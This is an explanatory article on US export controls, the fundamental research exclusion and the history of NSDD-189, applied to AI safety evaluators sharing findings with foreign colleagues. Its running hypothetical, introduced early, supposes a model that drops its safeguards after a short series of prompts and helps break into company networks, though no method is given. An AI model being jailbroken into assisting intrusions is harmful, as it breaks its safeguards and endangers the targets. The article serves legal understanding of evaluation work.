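# The fundamental research exclusion and the line between open science and controlled information

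## How export controls apply to information

Export controls are government rules on what may leave the country and who may receive it. In the United States they apply to information as well as goods, so an engineering drawing or a piece of source code can need a licence just as a machine tool can. Most academic research is not subject to them because of the fundamental research exclusion, which covers technology or software that arises from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. The policy behind the exclusion dates from 1985, before anyone was testing AI models for dangerous abilities, and how well the exclusion fits that work is an open question.

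Suppose an American evaluator in California is testing an unreleased model and finds a serious weakness. After a short series of prompts, the model drops its safeguards and helps with things it should refuse, such as breaking into a company's network. She wants to tell a Canadian colleague in the next room, who is in the country on a work visa, right away and publish the finding in a month or two. Telling him may legally be an export, though few people would think of it as one, and she would be doing it before anything about the finding is public.

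Her work is an AI safety evaluation, a structured test of whether a model has dangerous abilities, behaves unsafely or has safeguards that fail under pressure. Evaluators might grade a model's answers to questions about pathogens, give it a practice network to attack, or spend weeks trying to get it to comply with requests it normally refuses. The results, or evaluation findings, range from a single percentage to working attack code. Developers test their own models, usually before release. Outside evaluators include government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, nonprofits such as METR, and university groups. They often depend on the developer for early access and sometimes for confidential documents about how the model works. The developer may attach conditions to both.

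### What counts as an export

The two most relevant sets of rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the EAR, which cover civilian items with possible military uses and many items with no obvious military use. The State Department runs the ITAR, which cover weapons, other military items and related technical data, and its Directorate of Defense Trade Controls handles the day-to-day work. A licence is the agency's permission for a particular export to a particular recipient, and the exporter must have it before exporting. Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Regulatory Agencies* also lists the Treasury, the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which have their own export rules, but an AI evaluator is less likely to encounter those.

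BIS's *Part 734*, which sets out the scope of the EAR, counts any transmission of information out of the United States, in any manner, as an export, so an email to Toronto qualifies. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is also an export, known as a deemed export. BIS treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A release can happen without a document, through a conversation or by letting someone look at a screen, if what they see reveals the technology. The deemed export rule doesn't cover compiled programs (object code), but this rarely helps evaluators, because their attack scripts are usually source code.

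Whether the colleague is a foreign person depends on his immigration status. If he had a green card, there would be no deemed export, because BIS's *Deemed exports* says the rule does not apply to permanent residents or naturalised citizens. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, written for its researchers, also counts refugees, people with asylum and other protected individuals as US persons. A work visa does not exempt its holder. BIS's *Deemed Exports* lists universities, high-technology research institutions and the computer sector among the typical users of deemed export licences.

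Suppose the colleague was born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen. BIS treats him as Canadian because it goes by his most recent citizenship or permanent residency. If his status is unclear, BIS officials will look at his family, professional, financial and employment ties. The ITAR is stricter. According to the text reproduced on CustomsMobile, it treats a release of technical data to him as an export to every country where he has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency, so the same conversation is an export to both Iran and Canada. This can lead the State Department to refuse a licence, because it generally refuses them for countries under a US arms embargo.

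BIS does not count sending or storing unclassified technology abroad as an export if it is end-to-end encrypted to a specified standard and nobody intentionally stores it in one of a listed group of countries. Having access to the encrypted file is not a release either. But if the evaluator gives her colleague the password, knowing that he will then read the contents, she needs whatever authorisation she would have needed to give him the contents directly. The rules also apply once the information is abroad. If the Canadian goes home and explains the method to a French visitor in Toronto, that may be a deemed reexport to France.

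### Three questions, in order

To find out whether any of this calls for a licence, the evaluator has to take three questions in sequence:

1. Is the information subject to the regulations at all?
2. If it is, does it appear on a control list?
3. Does this recipient, or this use, need a licence?

BIS's *Part 732* gives the official version, with steps numbered up to 29, but for information leaving the United States it has the same basic structure.

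Everything in the United States is subject to the EAR, and so is everything of US origin wherever it is, unless a specific provision excludes it. The first exclusion for information covers anything that does not meet the EAR's definition of "technology". *Technology Definitions*, a page from DTSA, the Pentagon's technology security office, reproduces the EAR wording: information necessary for the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item. A bare score on a biology test arguably does not meet this definition, since nobody needs the score to build or run anything. Tested instructions for switching off a model's safeguards come much closer to meeting it.

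Information that counts as technology can still be outside the EAR. With narrow exceptions, the EAR does not cover information that is already published, released in a catalogue course at a university, or contained in an open patent application. Fundamental research is also excluded, under a test that depends mainly on whether the researchers are free to publish. Of these exclusions, this is the one that matters for a conversation held before there is a paper, because it covers information that arises during research as well as the results.

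If the answer to the first question is no, the evaluator has no obligations under the EAR, with one exception. BIS tells US persons to check that they are not supporting a nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons programme, even when the technology is publicly available.

Work that is "subject to the EAR" does not necessarily need an export licence. People who have just learned that their work is subject to the EAR tend to assume that it does, and BIS warns against this confusion in the text of the regulations. Even an office chair in San Francisco is subject to the EAR. Under BIS's *Part 736*, a transaction needs no licence unless a provision specifically requires one, and BIS says that only a relatively small percentage of exports subject to the EAR involve a licence application.

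To answer the second question, the evaluator consults the Commerce Control List. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and an item that is subject to the EAR but matches no entry is labelled EAR99. Exporters may classify their own items or ask BIS, which must answer. An exporter who misclassifies an item still has to obtain any licence that the correct entry requires. An official classification does not determine whether the item is subject to the EAR, so an evaluator who asks BIS for an ECCN gets no answer to the first question. BIS also keeps a series of temporary entries, where it can place an item while it decides on a permanent one.

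To find out whether a listed item needs a licence, the exporter starts with its ECCN entry, which gives one or more reasons for control. Entry 6A007, for gravity meters, lists national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism. The exporter then finds the matching columns in the Country Chart and reads across from the destination, which for a deemed export is the foreign colleague's country. An X in any of those columns means that the export needs a licence unless it qualifies for a licence exception, a standing permission with conditions. The chart does not apply to Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria, which have separate embargo rules.

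The country chart does not apply to unlisted items, but BIS's prohibitions on particular recipients and uses do, because they cover all items subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items. An exporter may not deal with a person whose export privileges BIS has denied. An exporter also may not, without authorisation, export even an unlisted item for the nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons uses that BIS defines, and "knowledge" of such a use includes having reason to know. Licence exceptions generally do not override these prohibitions. BIS can also impose a new licence requirement on one company by letter, without a public rulemaking.

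Under the ITAR, the first two questions become one, because the regulations cover only what is on the U.S. Munitions List and the related technical data and services. The Department of State's *Part 120—Purpose and Definitions* reverses the EAR's presumption for anything on that list: the exporter must obtain approval first unless an exemption applies. A civilian purpose does not by itself take an article off the list. If the State Department determines that something new provides a critical military or intelligence advantage that warrants control, it can place it in a holding category, Category XXI, until there is a proper entry for it. An official could plausibly make that case about an AI model that is very good at finding flaws in military software. Anyone unsure which agency's rules apply can ask for a formal ruling, and the Directorate must give a preliminary response within ten working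 days.

If the exclusion covers the evaluator's work, the first question settles the case under the EAR, and she can walk next door and tell the Canadian what she found. Stanford's *Fundamental Research* (2021) tells the university's staff much the same thing, that they generally need no licence to involve foreign persons in fundamental research. But it makes an exception for restricted technical information or code from a vendor or collaborator, which fits AI testing rather well. Anything the developer told the evaluator in confidence about the model's internals does not become fundamental research just because she used it in fundamental research.

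Now suppose her contract lets the developer veto publication, so the exclusion no longer applies. Her finding, if it is technology, is subject to the EAR. Unless a list entry describes it, it is EAR99, and she can still tell her colleague without a licence, so long as BIS has not denied him export privileges and she has no reason to think he wants the method for a weapons programme. Without the exclusion, she can no longer be sure quickly that she may tell him. But losing it prevents the conversation only if a list entry, an end-use rule or a letter from BIS covers the finding, which is a separate question.

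### Export-controlled, classified, proprietary and controlled unclassified information

Much of the confusion about controlled information comes from treating four different labels as degrees of the same secrecy. A person may need a licence to release export-controlled information to foreigners, but one US person may give it to another inside the country without permission, because BIS does not count that as an export.

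Classified information is more tightly restricted than export-controlled information. An official has designated it, under an executive order, because its disclosure could damage national security, and US citizenship alone does not entitle anyone to see it. The evaluator could share a classified finding with an American colleague only if the colleague had a clearance and needed the information for work. Exporters also use "classifying" to mean looking up an item's ECCN, so encryption software "classified under 5D002" may be an ordinary commercial product.

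Proprietary information is information that its owner withholds for business reasons and protects through contracts and trade-secret law. A developer's confidentiality agreement might forbid an evaluator to share information with Canadians and Americans alike, even if no government restricts it. Under BIS's *Part 734*, once a researcher or company decides to withhold technology contained in research results, that technology becomes subject to the EAR if it falls within the regulations' general scope. A company that withholds a finding only to avoid embarrassment can therefore make it subject to export controls, even if national security played no part in the decision.

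Controlled unclassified information is unclassified material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or allows agencies to protect. The category covers only information that the government holds, or that someone else holds or produces on its behalf. Evaluators therefore usually encounter it through a federal contract. A nonprofit that tests a model with private money and uses nothing from an agency does not create any.

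These labels overlap. An evaluator working under a federal contract could write a single report that contains the developer's trade secrets, counts as controlled unclassified information because of the contract, and includes export-controlled technology. Some of the overlap is written into the definitions. eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data*, a continuously updated online version of the ITAR definition, includes classified information relating to defence articles in "technical data", so a person who passes such material to a foreigner has broken the export rules as well as the secrecy rules. Under the EAR, only unclassified technology can count as "published", so a classified finding leaked onto a public website does not qualify.

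## NSDD-189: its origin, text and present standing

The policy behind the exclusion is National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), a document of about one page that President Ronald Reagan issued on 21 September 1985. It followed eight years of argument, starting with cryptography, over what American researchers could publish.

### The cryptographers and the NSA

Until the mid-1970s, cryptography in the United States was largely the business of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. In 1976 Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, and his student Whitfield Diffie published the principles that underlie modern cryptography. They had used no classified material. According to an internal agency history quoted in Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), the NSA still regarded their technique as classified.

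In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, the engineering society that had published Hellman's papers, to warn that articles and talks on encryption might break the ITAR. He gave only his home address, but reporters at *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. Admiral Bobby Inman, who had just become the agency's director, denied that it was trying to suppress research, and a Senate committee concluded that Meyer had acted on his own. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal and doubted that a prosecution would survive a First Amendment challenge. He also told Hellman that if a court found him guilty, the university could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. The government took no action when Hellman presented his students' papers for them that October. He did so because a court case would have been harder on them than on a tenured professor.

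*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes other ways the government could intervene, including through the patent system. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, to keep secret the principles of an encryption device he had invented, or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office did not justify the order, set an end date or mention any way to appeal. It withdrew the order that June, after protests.

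Another was research funding. From 1977 the National Science Foundation (NSF) sent cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment. In 1980 Inman wrote that publishing the likely results of two proposals, from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, would seriously harm national security. The NSA suggested that both men discuss funding with it. The NSF funded both proposals itself, but Adleman's award letter required him to withhold any potentially classifiable result for up to 60 days while the government reviewed it. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to that wording and negotiated a different version.

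Inman also sought a law restricting cryptographic research, but failed, so he asked researchers to cooperate voluntarily. In 1980 the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not assess how much secrecy was needed. It proposed that the NSA invite authors to send in manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. If the NSA wanted changes, it would explain why as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser, but was free to disregard both the NSA and the committee. Davida, a member of the study group, dissented because he feared that the voluntary system would become compulsory.

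By 1982 about 46 papers had gone through the scheme. The NSA saw security problems in two and resolved both with the authors, but it still worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through. Wallerstein noted that cryptography was an unusual field, with a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and fewer than 100 papers a year. The reviewing agency also knew the subject well. The scheme lasted about a decade and then, in Inman's words, "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied.

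### What the Corson panel found

By 1982 officials' concerns had spread beyond codes, and they believed that the Soviet Union was using American research to build better weapons. Lawrence Brady, an assistant secretary of commerce, compared Soviet intelligence collection to "a gigantic vacuum cleaner" and counted academics' dislike of regulation among the weaknesses it exploited. That year the Defense Department learned that Soviet-bloc visitors would attend an optics meeting in San Diego. Days before the session, it warned many speakers that their unclassified talks might break their contracts or the export rules. Speakers withdrew more than 150 of the 626 papers. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) pointed out that most of these came from government employees or from projects the department had funded, so it was hard to see why the department's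 funding officers had not reviewed them earlier.

That report came from a panel that the Defense Department and NSF sponsored to study whether scientific communication needed controls. Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, chaired the panel. The CIA, the FBI and the Defense Intelligence Agency briefed all the members at the secret level. Six members with the highest clearances held two further meetings with intelligence officials and wrote a separate memorandum, which has a public version.

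The panel listed 17 channels through which technology could leak, including legal purchases, trade shows, bribery, espionage, academic exchanges and the open literature. Intelligence officials told the panel that Soviet and East European intelligence services had obtained about 70 percent of the militarily significant technology the Soviet Union acquired. Most of the rest came from legal purchases, publications and other Soviet organisations, and only a small percentage from contact with scientists and students. Investigators had documented some serious individual losses, but none involved open scientific communication.

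The incidents at universities nearly all concerned visitors. Some Soviet-bloc scientists had studied subjects outside their agreed field or evaded limits on their travel, and one or two had done something clearly illegal. Some had spent what intelligence officers considered too much time in the library. Deutch, Killian and colleagues (1982) wrote in *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel* that most American researchers would look suspicious on their own campuses by that standard. The intelligence agencies were most concerned about know-how, the practical skill that a visitor picks up by working in a laboratory for months and that rarely appears in a paper.

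This evidence is weaker than the panel's firm summary suggests. The government had only begun to study the problem systematically in late 1981, and the intelligence agencies had given priority to larger leaks than open communication. To show that a university had caused real damage, an analyst would have to trace information from an American laboratory to a Soviet collector, then into Soviet industry and finally into a weapon. The evidence on those last two steps was fragmentary. The panel admitted that its negative finding was open to different interpretations. It also reported the intelligence agencies' view that Soviet interest in universities was growing, but the panel thought it was too early to draw conclusions from that.

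The panel recommended leaving most university research free of any restriction and considering classification for government-supported work that would demonstrably lead to military products soon. In between it saw a small "gray area". Research could fall there only if it met four conditions:

- The technology was developing rapidly, with little time between basic science and application.
- It had direct military applications, or it was dual-use and involved production techniques.
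- The Soviet Union would gain a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States was the only source, or any other source was a friendly country with equally secure controls.

For government-funded research in the gray area, the panel would have let agencies write contracts that excluded nationals of designated countries from the project and gave the agency 60 days to review manuscripts. The agency could request changes but not insist on them. The panel did not want anyone to use the EAR or the ITAR for this research.

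### The text, clause by clause

Reagan adopted the Corson panel's main finding but dropped its gray area between classified and unrestricted research. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) cites the Corson study as background and then sets out a policy that research is either classified or unrestricted, unless a statute provides otherwise.

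The directive applies to "federally-funded fundamental research at colleges, universities, and laboratories". Lewis Branscomb, then IBM's chief scientist, argued in *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* (1985) that this was not limited to universities and in principle included open research in corporate laboratories. He may be right about corporate laboratories, but the research must still be federally funded. The directive therefore doesn't cover a nonprofit that tests AI models with donated money or a developer that tests its own model at its own expense. Both have to rely on the export regulations, which are worded differently.

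NSDD-189 defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". It distinguishes this from proprietary research and from industrial development, design, production and product utilisation, whose results companies or governments ordinarily restrict. "Ordinarily" could refer to the habits of a field or to the plans for a particular project, and these can differ, for instance when a university group does academic-looking research under a confidentiality agreement. The definition also does not specify how to classify a project that publishes some results and withholds others.

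The directive then states the principle that universities like to quote, that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". It sets no test of what is possible and names nobody to apply one, so taken alone the principle is a preference. The principle also covers only the products of research and does not mention the equipment or confidential information used in it.

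The sentence on classification is firmer. It makes classification "the mechanism" for controlling information from this research when national security requires control. An agency uneasy about an unclassified project can't rely on the directive to demand a 60-day manuscript review or to exclude certain nationalities. The Corson panel would have allowed both in the gray area, so on paper Reagan gave researchers more freedom than the panel had asked for. But the directive does not define what should be classified, which depended on an executive order Reagan had issued in 1982.

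Before awarding a grant or contract, agencies must also decide whether classification is appropriate. This gives a university the chance to decline secret work, as Branscomb expected many campuses to do. But agencies must also review their awards periodically for potential classification, so a project that starts out open can become secret. The directive does not specify how often these reviews should happen, how long they may take, or what a researcher should do if she has already described the result at a conference.

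Finally, agencies may not restrict the "conduct or reporting" of unclassified fundamental research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". Branscomb called this exception a second, more subtle "out" that would need watching. The laws behind the EAR and the ITAR are such statutes, so NSDD-189 does not exempt anyone from export controls. The exclusion that researchers rely on is in the regulations, which Commerce was redrafting at the time, and Branscomb thought the National Security Council had a duty to make them consistent with the directive. The exception also preserves the invention secrecy law that the Patent Office had used against Davida.

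All of these instructions are for federal agencies, so they do not stop a company from controlling what its contractors publish. They also include no remedy for a researcher whose funding agency ignores them.

### Is it still in force?

Reagan described the policy as that of "this Administration", so its survival depended on his successors. In February 2001 COGR, an association of research universities, noted that nobody had revoked it. The best-known reaffirmation came that November, seven weeks after the September 11 attacks, when Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, answered a letter from Harold Brown of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. In *Condoleezza Rice Letter on NSDD-189*, Rice (2001) wrote on the president's behalf that the directive "shall remain in effect" and that the administration would make sure agencies followed it. Universities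 have relied on that sentence ever since. But it begins with "In the interim" because the administration was about to review its export controls on basic research, so strictly Rice promised to keep the policy until the review produced something else.

In May 2010 Ashton Carter, the Defense Department's under secretary for acquisition, sent the military services a memorandum on fundamental research that closely followed one from 2008. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) could not tell what had prompted it. Under the memorandum, work paid for from the basic research budget counts as "contracted fundamental research" whether it takes place in a university or a company. Work paid for from the applied research budget counts if it takes place on a university campus, except in rare cases where it is likely to reveal critical details of military systems or manufacturing and the contract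 records the restrictions. Applied research at an off-campus nonprofit would not automatically qualify.

Carter told officials not to structure or manage these awards in a way that would bring them under export controls, and not to restrict publication or foreign researchers. Exceptions needed approval from senior management. Restrictions on the main contractor were not to apply to a university subcontractor doing fundamental research.

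The 2008 and 2010 memoranda, however, both widened Reagan's exception for statutes to include regulations and executive orders. An agency can write a regulation far more easily than Congress can pass a law, so the wider exception gives the government more ways to restrict unclassified research while still saying it complies with NSDD-189.

The National Academies' *Optimizing the Nation's Investment in Academic Research* (2016) said the directive was still in effect but criticized how agencies applied it. Reagan's directive had protected the conduct of research as well as its reporting, but the government generally applied the exclusion only to results. A foreign student might therefore be free to read a paper but need a licence to use an instrument in the laboratory that produced it.

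NSF then asked JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the government, how to respond to worries about foreign influence, particularly from China. In *Fundamental Research Security* (2019), JASON found enough verified cases of unethical conduct to justify concern, but it also thought that some of what investigators had called theft was ordinary sharing between colleagues. JASON wrote, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, that controls on areas of fundamental research beyond those in NSDD-189 were "neither feasible nor desirable". It preferred to treat many of the problems as matters of research integrity, and it urged NSF to reaffirm the directive's principles.

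JASON returned to the subject in *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (2024), after Congress told NSF to do more about sensitive research. One appendix considers whether NSF could use the rules for controlled unclassified information to create new controls on fundamental research. Such controls would create the kind of middle category that Reagan left out. JASON reaffirmed the 1985 policy and recommended reviewing risks project by project instead of restricting whole fields, as Taylor (2024) reported in *JASON Urges Caution in Adding New Research Security Controls*.

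JASON is only an adviser, however, and the official reaffirmations mentioned in its slides are those of 2001 and 2010. In 2025 and 2026 the administration does not appear to have revoked NSDD-189 or publicly endorsed it. A presidential directive normally stands until a president withdraws or replaces it, so NSDD-189 is probably still in force. Even if the president revoked it, the exclusion is now part of the export regulations and would remain there until the agencies amended them.

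### Newer pressures

Recent research-security measures mostly leave publication alone. They affect who gets federal money and whom the recipients may work with.

National Security Presidential Memorandum 33, which the first Trump administration issued in January 2021, set new research-security expectations for universities that receive a lot of federal research money (EDUCAUSE Review, *FDP/EDUCAUSE Research Cybersecurity Program Effective Practices*, 2026). To carry it out, the Pentagon introduced security reviews of the fundamental research it is asked to fund. *Policy for Risk-Based Security Reviews of Fundamental Research* (Nair, 2023), a presentation by the Pentagon's director of basic research, lists mitigation and rejection among the possible outcomes. An official can therefore reject a project on security grounds even if everyone agrees that its results should be public.

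The Pentagon also keeps a list of foreign institutions of concern, known as the Section 1286 list after a provision in a defence authorisation act. In July 2026 it expanded the list to 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran, including Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities. Since fiscal year 2026 the department may not fund fundamental research that involves collaboration with any of them. China's government opposes the list, and its state-owned newspaper China Daily reports in *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026) that the ban extends to equipment sharing and co-authorship, and that universities are unsure whether it covers informal communication. If the evaluator worked at a university on a Pentagon grant, she could lose the grant for writing her paper with somebody at Fudan, even though she could publish the finding for anyone in Shanghai to read.

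In August 2026 the Pentagon ordered 30 American universities to investigate their ties to China, Russia and Iran by the end of the month or risk losing federal funding, according to the science-policy newsletter *The Week of Aug 24, 2026* (AIP, 2026). By October institutions had cut foreign research ties to comply, as Peck (2026) reported in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*.

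The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), also from August, makes protecting research from "foreign theft, diversion, and exploitation" one of its four aims and names AI among its priority technologies, though it states that such efforts must not unduly slow innovation. AIP reports that the strategy tightens restrictions on passing know-how to China in AI, semiconductors and several other fields. NSF has dropped some of its most controversial plans for new grant rules but still proposes to restrict international partnerships. *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that research organisations warned the restrictions could discourage collaborations that benefit the United States.

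Whether all this is consistent with NSDD-189 depends on the word "conduct". A rule about whom a grantee may write papers with looks very much like a restriction on the conduct of research. The government has a good defense of rules that Congress wrote, because the directive makes an exception for statutes. It can also argue that when an agency rejects a proposal, there is no federally funded research to restrict. That argument doesn't cover conditions on grants the agency does award, for which the government needs a statute or a later presidential instruction overriding Reagan's.

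## What counts as fundamental research in the export regulations

The exclusion is in section 734.8 of the EAR. BIS's online copy of the section, *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, sets two conditions. The technology or software must come from fundamental research, and it must be "intended to be published". Someone new to the regulations would probably misread both conditions.

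The exclusion applies to what arises during research, so it covers failed experiments, half-finished analyses and the code a researcher writes. When BIS proposed to revise the section in 2015, its draft mentioned only technology, which would have left out code. Thirty-two commenters objected, many of them pointing out that researchers may write up a finding in a computer language as well as in English, and BIS added software.

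### The research must be fundamental

Paragraph (c) of the section defines research in science, engineering or mathematics as fundamental if its results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the research community" and the researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The definition doesn't require research to be driven by curiosity or far from the market, as the everyday use of the term suggests, so a study of why a commercial battery catches fire can qualify as easily as a study of neutrinos.

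BIS first proposed to copy the definition in NSDD-189, with its contrast between research and industrial design, but also asked for comments on a shorter version. Thirteen commenters generally preferred a simpler definition, and seven wanted the NSDD-189 wording. Twenty disliked the term "non-proprietary" in the shorter version, mostly because they found it vague. BIS adopted a short definition in its final rule, *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), and replaced "non-proprietary" with the commenters' phrase about restrictions the researchers have accepted. It also added mathematics to the definition because one of its advisory committees had asked for a broader one.

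The short definition may be slightly broader than Reagan's, although BIS believed that the two had the same scope apart from mathematics. Under the NSDD-189 wording, an official could argue that a project was product design and therefore not fundamental, however openly the company published it. Under the current text, the official would have to argue that the project was not research at all, but could still cite BIS's statement that it had not meant to change the scope.

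The word "ordinarily" is as ambiguous in the EAR as it is in NSDD-189, but it matters less in the EAR because whether research meets the definition also depends on what the particular researchers agreed to.

### The results must be intended to be published

Under paragraph (b), results are intended to be published "to the extent that the researchers are free to publish" them without restriction. The test depends mostly on this freedom, rather than on whether the researcher has a plan, such as a draft and a target journal. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* adds that research meant for publication counts even if no journal ever accepts it.

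A researcher's own plans matter only when she decides to withhold a result. The exclusion still covers a method that a chemist has not yet written up, but not one she has decided to keep secret.

Accepting a restriction can make research fail both conditions, but it is unclear how they apply to a project that is only partly restricted. Suppose a team may publish everything except one manufacturing step. The team has accepted a restriction, so perhaps none of its research is fundamental under paragraph (c). But paragraph (b) covers results "to the extent" that the team may publish them, so perhaps only the manufacturing step loses the exclusion.

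The text fits better with the narrower loss, in which only the restricted technology loses the exclusion. BIS's notes to the section refer to particular technology "contained in research results". They treat restricted technology as not intended for publication, but they don't reclassify the whole project. A cautious institution may still not want to rely on this reading. Berkeley Lab warns its staff that research becomes export-controlled if they sign a confidentiality agreement related to it or let a sponsor dictate which results they can publish.

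The text of section 734.8 has not changed since BIS adopted it in June 2016. According to the Office of the Federal Register's *List of CFR Sections Affected* (2025), the only parts of Part 734 that BIS amended in 2025 were sections 734.4 and 734.9, which deal with foreign-made goods. No 2026 rule appears to have amended section 734.8, and BIS still presents the 2016 wording as current.

### What the exclusion leaves out

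The exclusion does not cover physical things. Two commenters on the 2015 proposal asked BIS to exclude commodities that result from fundamental research. The agency refused in the final rule because it thought the policy behind the exclusion applied only to technology and software. A laboratory can therefore publish the design of a new sensor and still need a licence to send the sensor to a collaborator. Brookhaven National Laboratory reminds its researchers that the machinery, instruments, software and technology they use during a project could still be controlled.

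The Entity List is a BIS list of foreign organisations, each with its own licensing requirements. BIS advises that these requirements do not apply when a collaboration with a listed organisation remains limited to fundamental research. But if the American partner sends the organisation an instrument or a proprietary program, that export may need a licence.

Controlled technology that someone brings into a project also stays controlled. BIS's 2015 draft had a long note on such "inputs", and six commenters complained that it arbitrarily narrowed the conduct of fundamental research that NSDD-189 protects. BIS kept the principle but shortened the note. Under the current note, the exclusion does not apply to technology or software "subject to the EAR" that someone releases to researchers for their work. The note does not affect material that is not subject to the EAR, such as material that came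 out of earlier fundamental research.

A supplier can avoid the problem by giving the researchers material it intends to make public. Under a provision BIS added in 2016, a dataset or algorithm counts as already published when someone submits it to researchers doing fundamental research, intending it to become public if accepted for publication. A company that hands over a confidential design manual can't use this provision.

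One commenter on the 2015 proposal argued that classification was the only way the government could restrict research it had funded, as NSDD-189 seems to suggest. BIS replied in the final rule that this was incorrect. BIS has authority under the EAR to control unclassified technology for national security, foreign policy or other reasons, and government-funded research that does not meet the test in section 734.8 remains subject to the EAR whether or not it is classified.

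### Information that is already published

Section 734.7 separately excludes published information, however it was produced. According to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is published when the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, such as in a public library, on an open website or in a talk at a conference open to anyone interested. Even an engineering manual that isn't research qualifies once its owner posts it online.

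Some commenters found this alarming. One pointed out that releasing controlled technology would apparently make it no longer controlled. Another called internet posting a loophole, since the site might be obscure and the rule set no minimum posting time. BIS confirmed that published technology is not subject to the EAR, and said that other laws address posting by someone who is not the rightful owner.

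Publishing doesn't need a licence either. COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations* (2001) reproduces official questions and answers that BIS's predecessor attached to the EAR. One concerns a scientist whose subject was on the control list for every country except Canada. The agency told him he could send his paper to a foreign publisher, because the EAR did not cover technology that the transaction itself would make public.

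The two exclusions overlap shortly before publication. Under section 734.7, information counts as published when someone submits a manuscript to an editor, a conference organiser or a co-author, foreign or domestic, intending it to become public if accepted. So if the evaluator in California makes her Canadian colleague a co-author, she can send him the draft even if her work was not fundamental research. A conversation before any draft exists is harder to fit under section 734.7, so she needs section 734.8 for that.

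Publication has two exceptions. Computer files that a machine can use directly to make certain firearms or their frames remain subject to the EAR after someone posts them online. So does much published encryption software, unless it meets further conditions. Before 2016, BIS also denied the fundamental research exclusion to certain controlled encryption software. That restriction is no longer in section 734.8, but its absence is little reason to think such software is now excluded, because a note elsewhere in Part 734 keeps encryption source code in electronic form subject to the EAR.

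### What changed in 2016

Before 2016, the rule depended on where the researcher worked. Research at an accredited American university "normally" counted as fundamental. Federal agencies and federally funded research and development centres, which outside organisations run for the government, could designate their own research as fundamental under any suitable system they devised. Company research counted only "at such time and to the extent that" the researchers were free to release it without restriction or delay for proprietary or national security reasons. Under the 2010 edition of the BIS regulations, the company rule also applied to anyone who worked elsewhere, such as at an independent nonprofit.

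BIS replaced all this with the single test in use today. The type of institution now matters only for one kind of prepublication review, which federal agencies and their research centres may carry out on their own scientists' work. Nonprofits and companies mainly gained clarity, since BIS said it did not mean to change the scope of the exclusion, and a company's researchers could already qualify if they were free to publish.

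BIS did remove the reference to delay, after a commenter pointed out that papers are often late for reasons unrelated to their sensitivity. BIS agreed that the deciding factor was the freedom to publish without restriction. A nonprofit therefore does not lose the exclusion because other work delays its report. The change may not help a company that forbids publication until a product launch, since its researchers are not free to publish until then.

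Eleven commenters wanted BIS to keep the sentence that presumed university research to be fundamental. BIS took it out of the regulation but said that the presumption still existed, and moved it to the guidance on its website. A university project that fails the test still doesn't qualify, but officials start by assuming that a university's work does, an assumption they don't make for a nonprofit doing identical work.

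### The military and nuclear versions

The ITAR are much more restrictive for anyone outside a university. They exclude information in the "public domain", which information can enter through fundamental research. This must be basic or applied research in science and engineering at an accredited institution of higher learning in the United States, so companies and independent nonprofits do not qualify. They can use other routes into the public domain, such as a library or a conference, but the conference has to be in the United States, and one route requires approval from the relevant government agency.

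Oklahoma State University quotes the ITAR definition, now at 22 CFR 120.34. Under it, a university loses the exclusion if it accepts restrictions on publishing the results, or if it takes federal money for a project that comes with specific controls on access and dissemination. University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* adds that the exclusion does not apply when a researcher provides the information as part of a defence service, which can be as simple as teaching a foreigner how to design a military item.

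The State Department proposed a revision of these definitions in 2015, alongside BIS's. Eleven commenters told BIS that the two agencies' proposed standards for prepublication review differed enough to make compliance difficult, and asked both to adopt the EAR standard. State postponed its revision in 2016, and its definition is still limited to research at accredited universities.

The Energy Department also has a rule, 10 CFR Part 810, on American assistance to foreign nuclear programmes, including know-how about reactors and fuel. It exempts the results of fundamental research, under a definition that follows NSDD-189 more closely than the EAR's current definition does. Brookhaven tells staff that they must work out which of the three definitions applies before they publish.

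| Rule | Who qualifies | For what | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAR, 15 CFR 734.8 | Researchers at any kind of institution | Technology and software that arise during or result from the research | Accepting a restriction on publication, or deciding to keep the results back |
| ITAR, 22 CFR 120.34 | Researchers at accredited US institutions of higher learning | Information from basic and applied research in science and engineering | Accepting a restriction on publication, or federal funding with specific access and dissemination controls |
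| Part 810, 10 CFR 810 | Researchers at any kind of institution | Results of basic and applied research in science and engineering | Proprietary or national security restrictions on the results |

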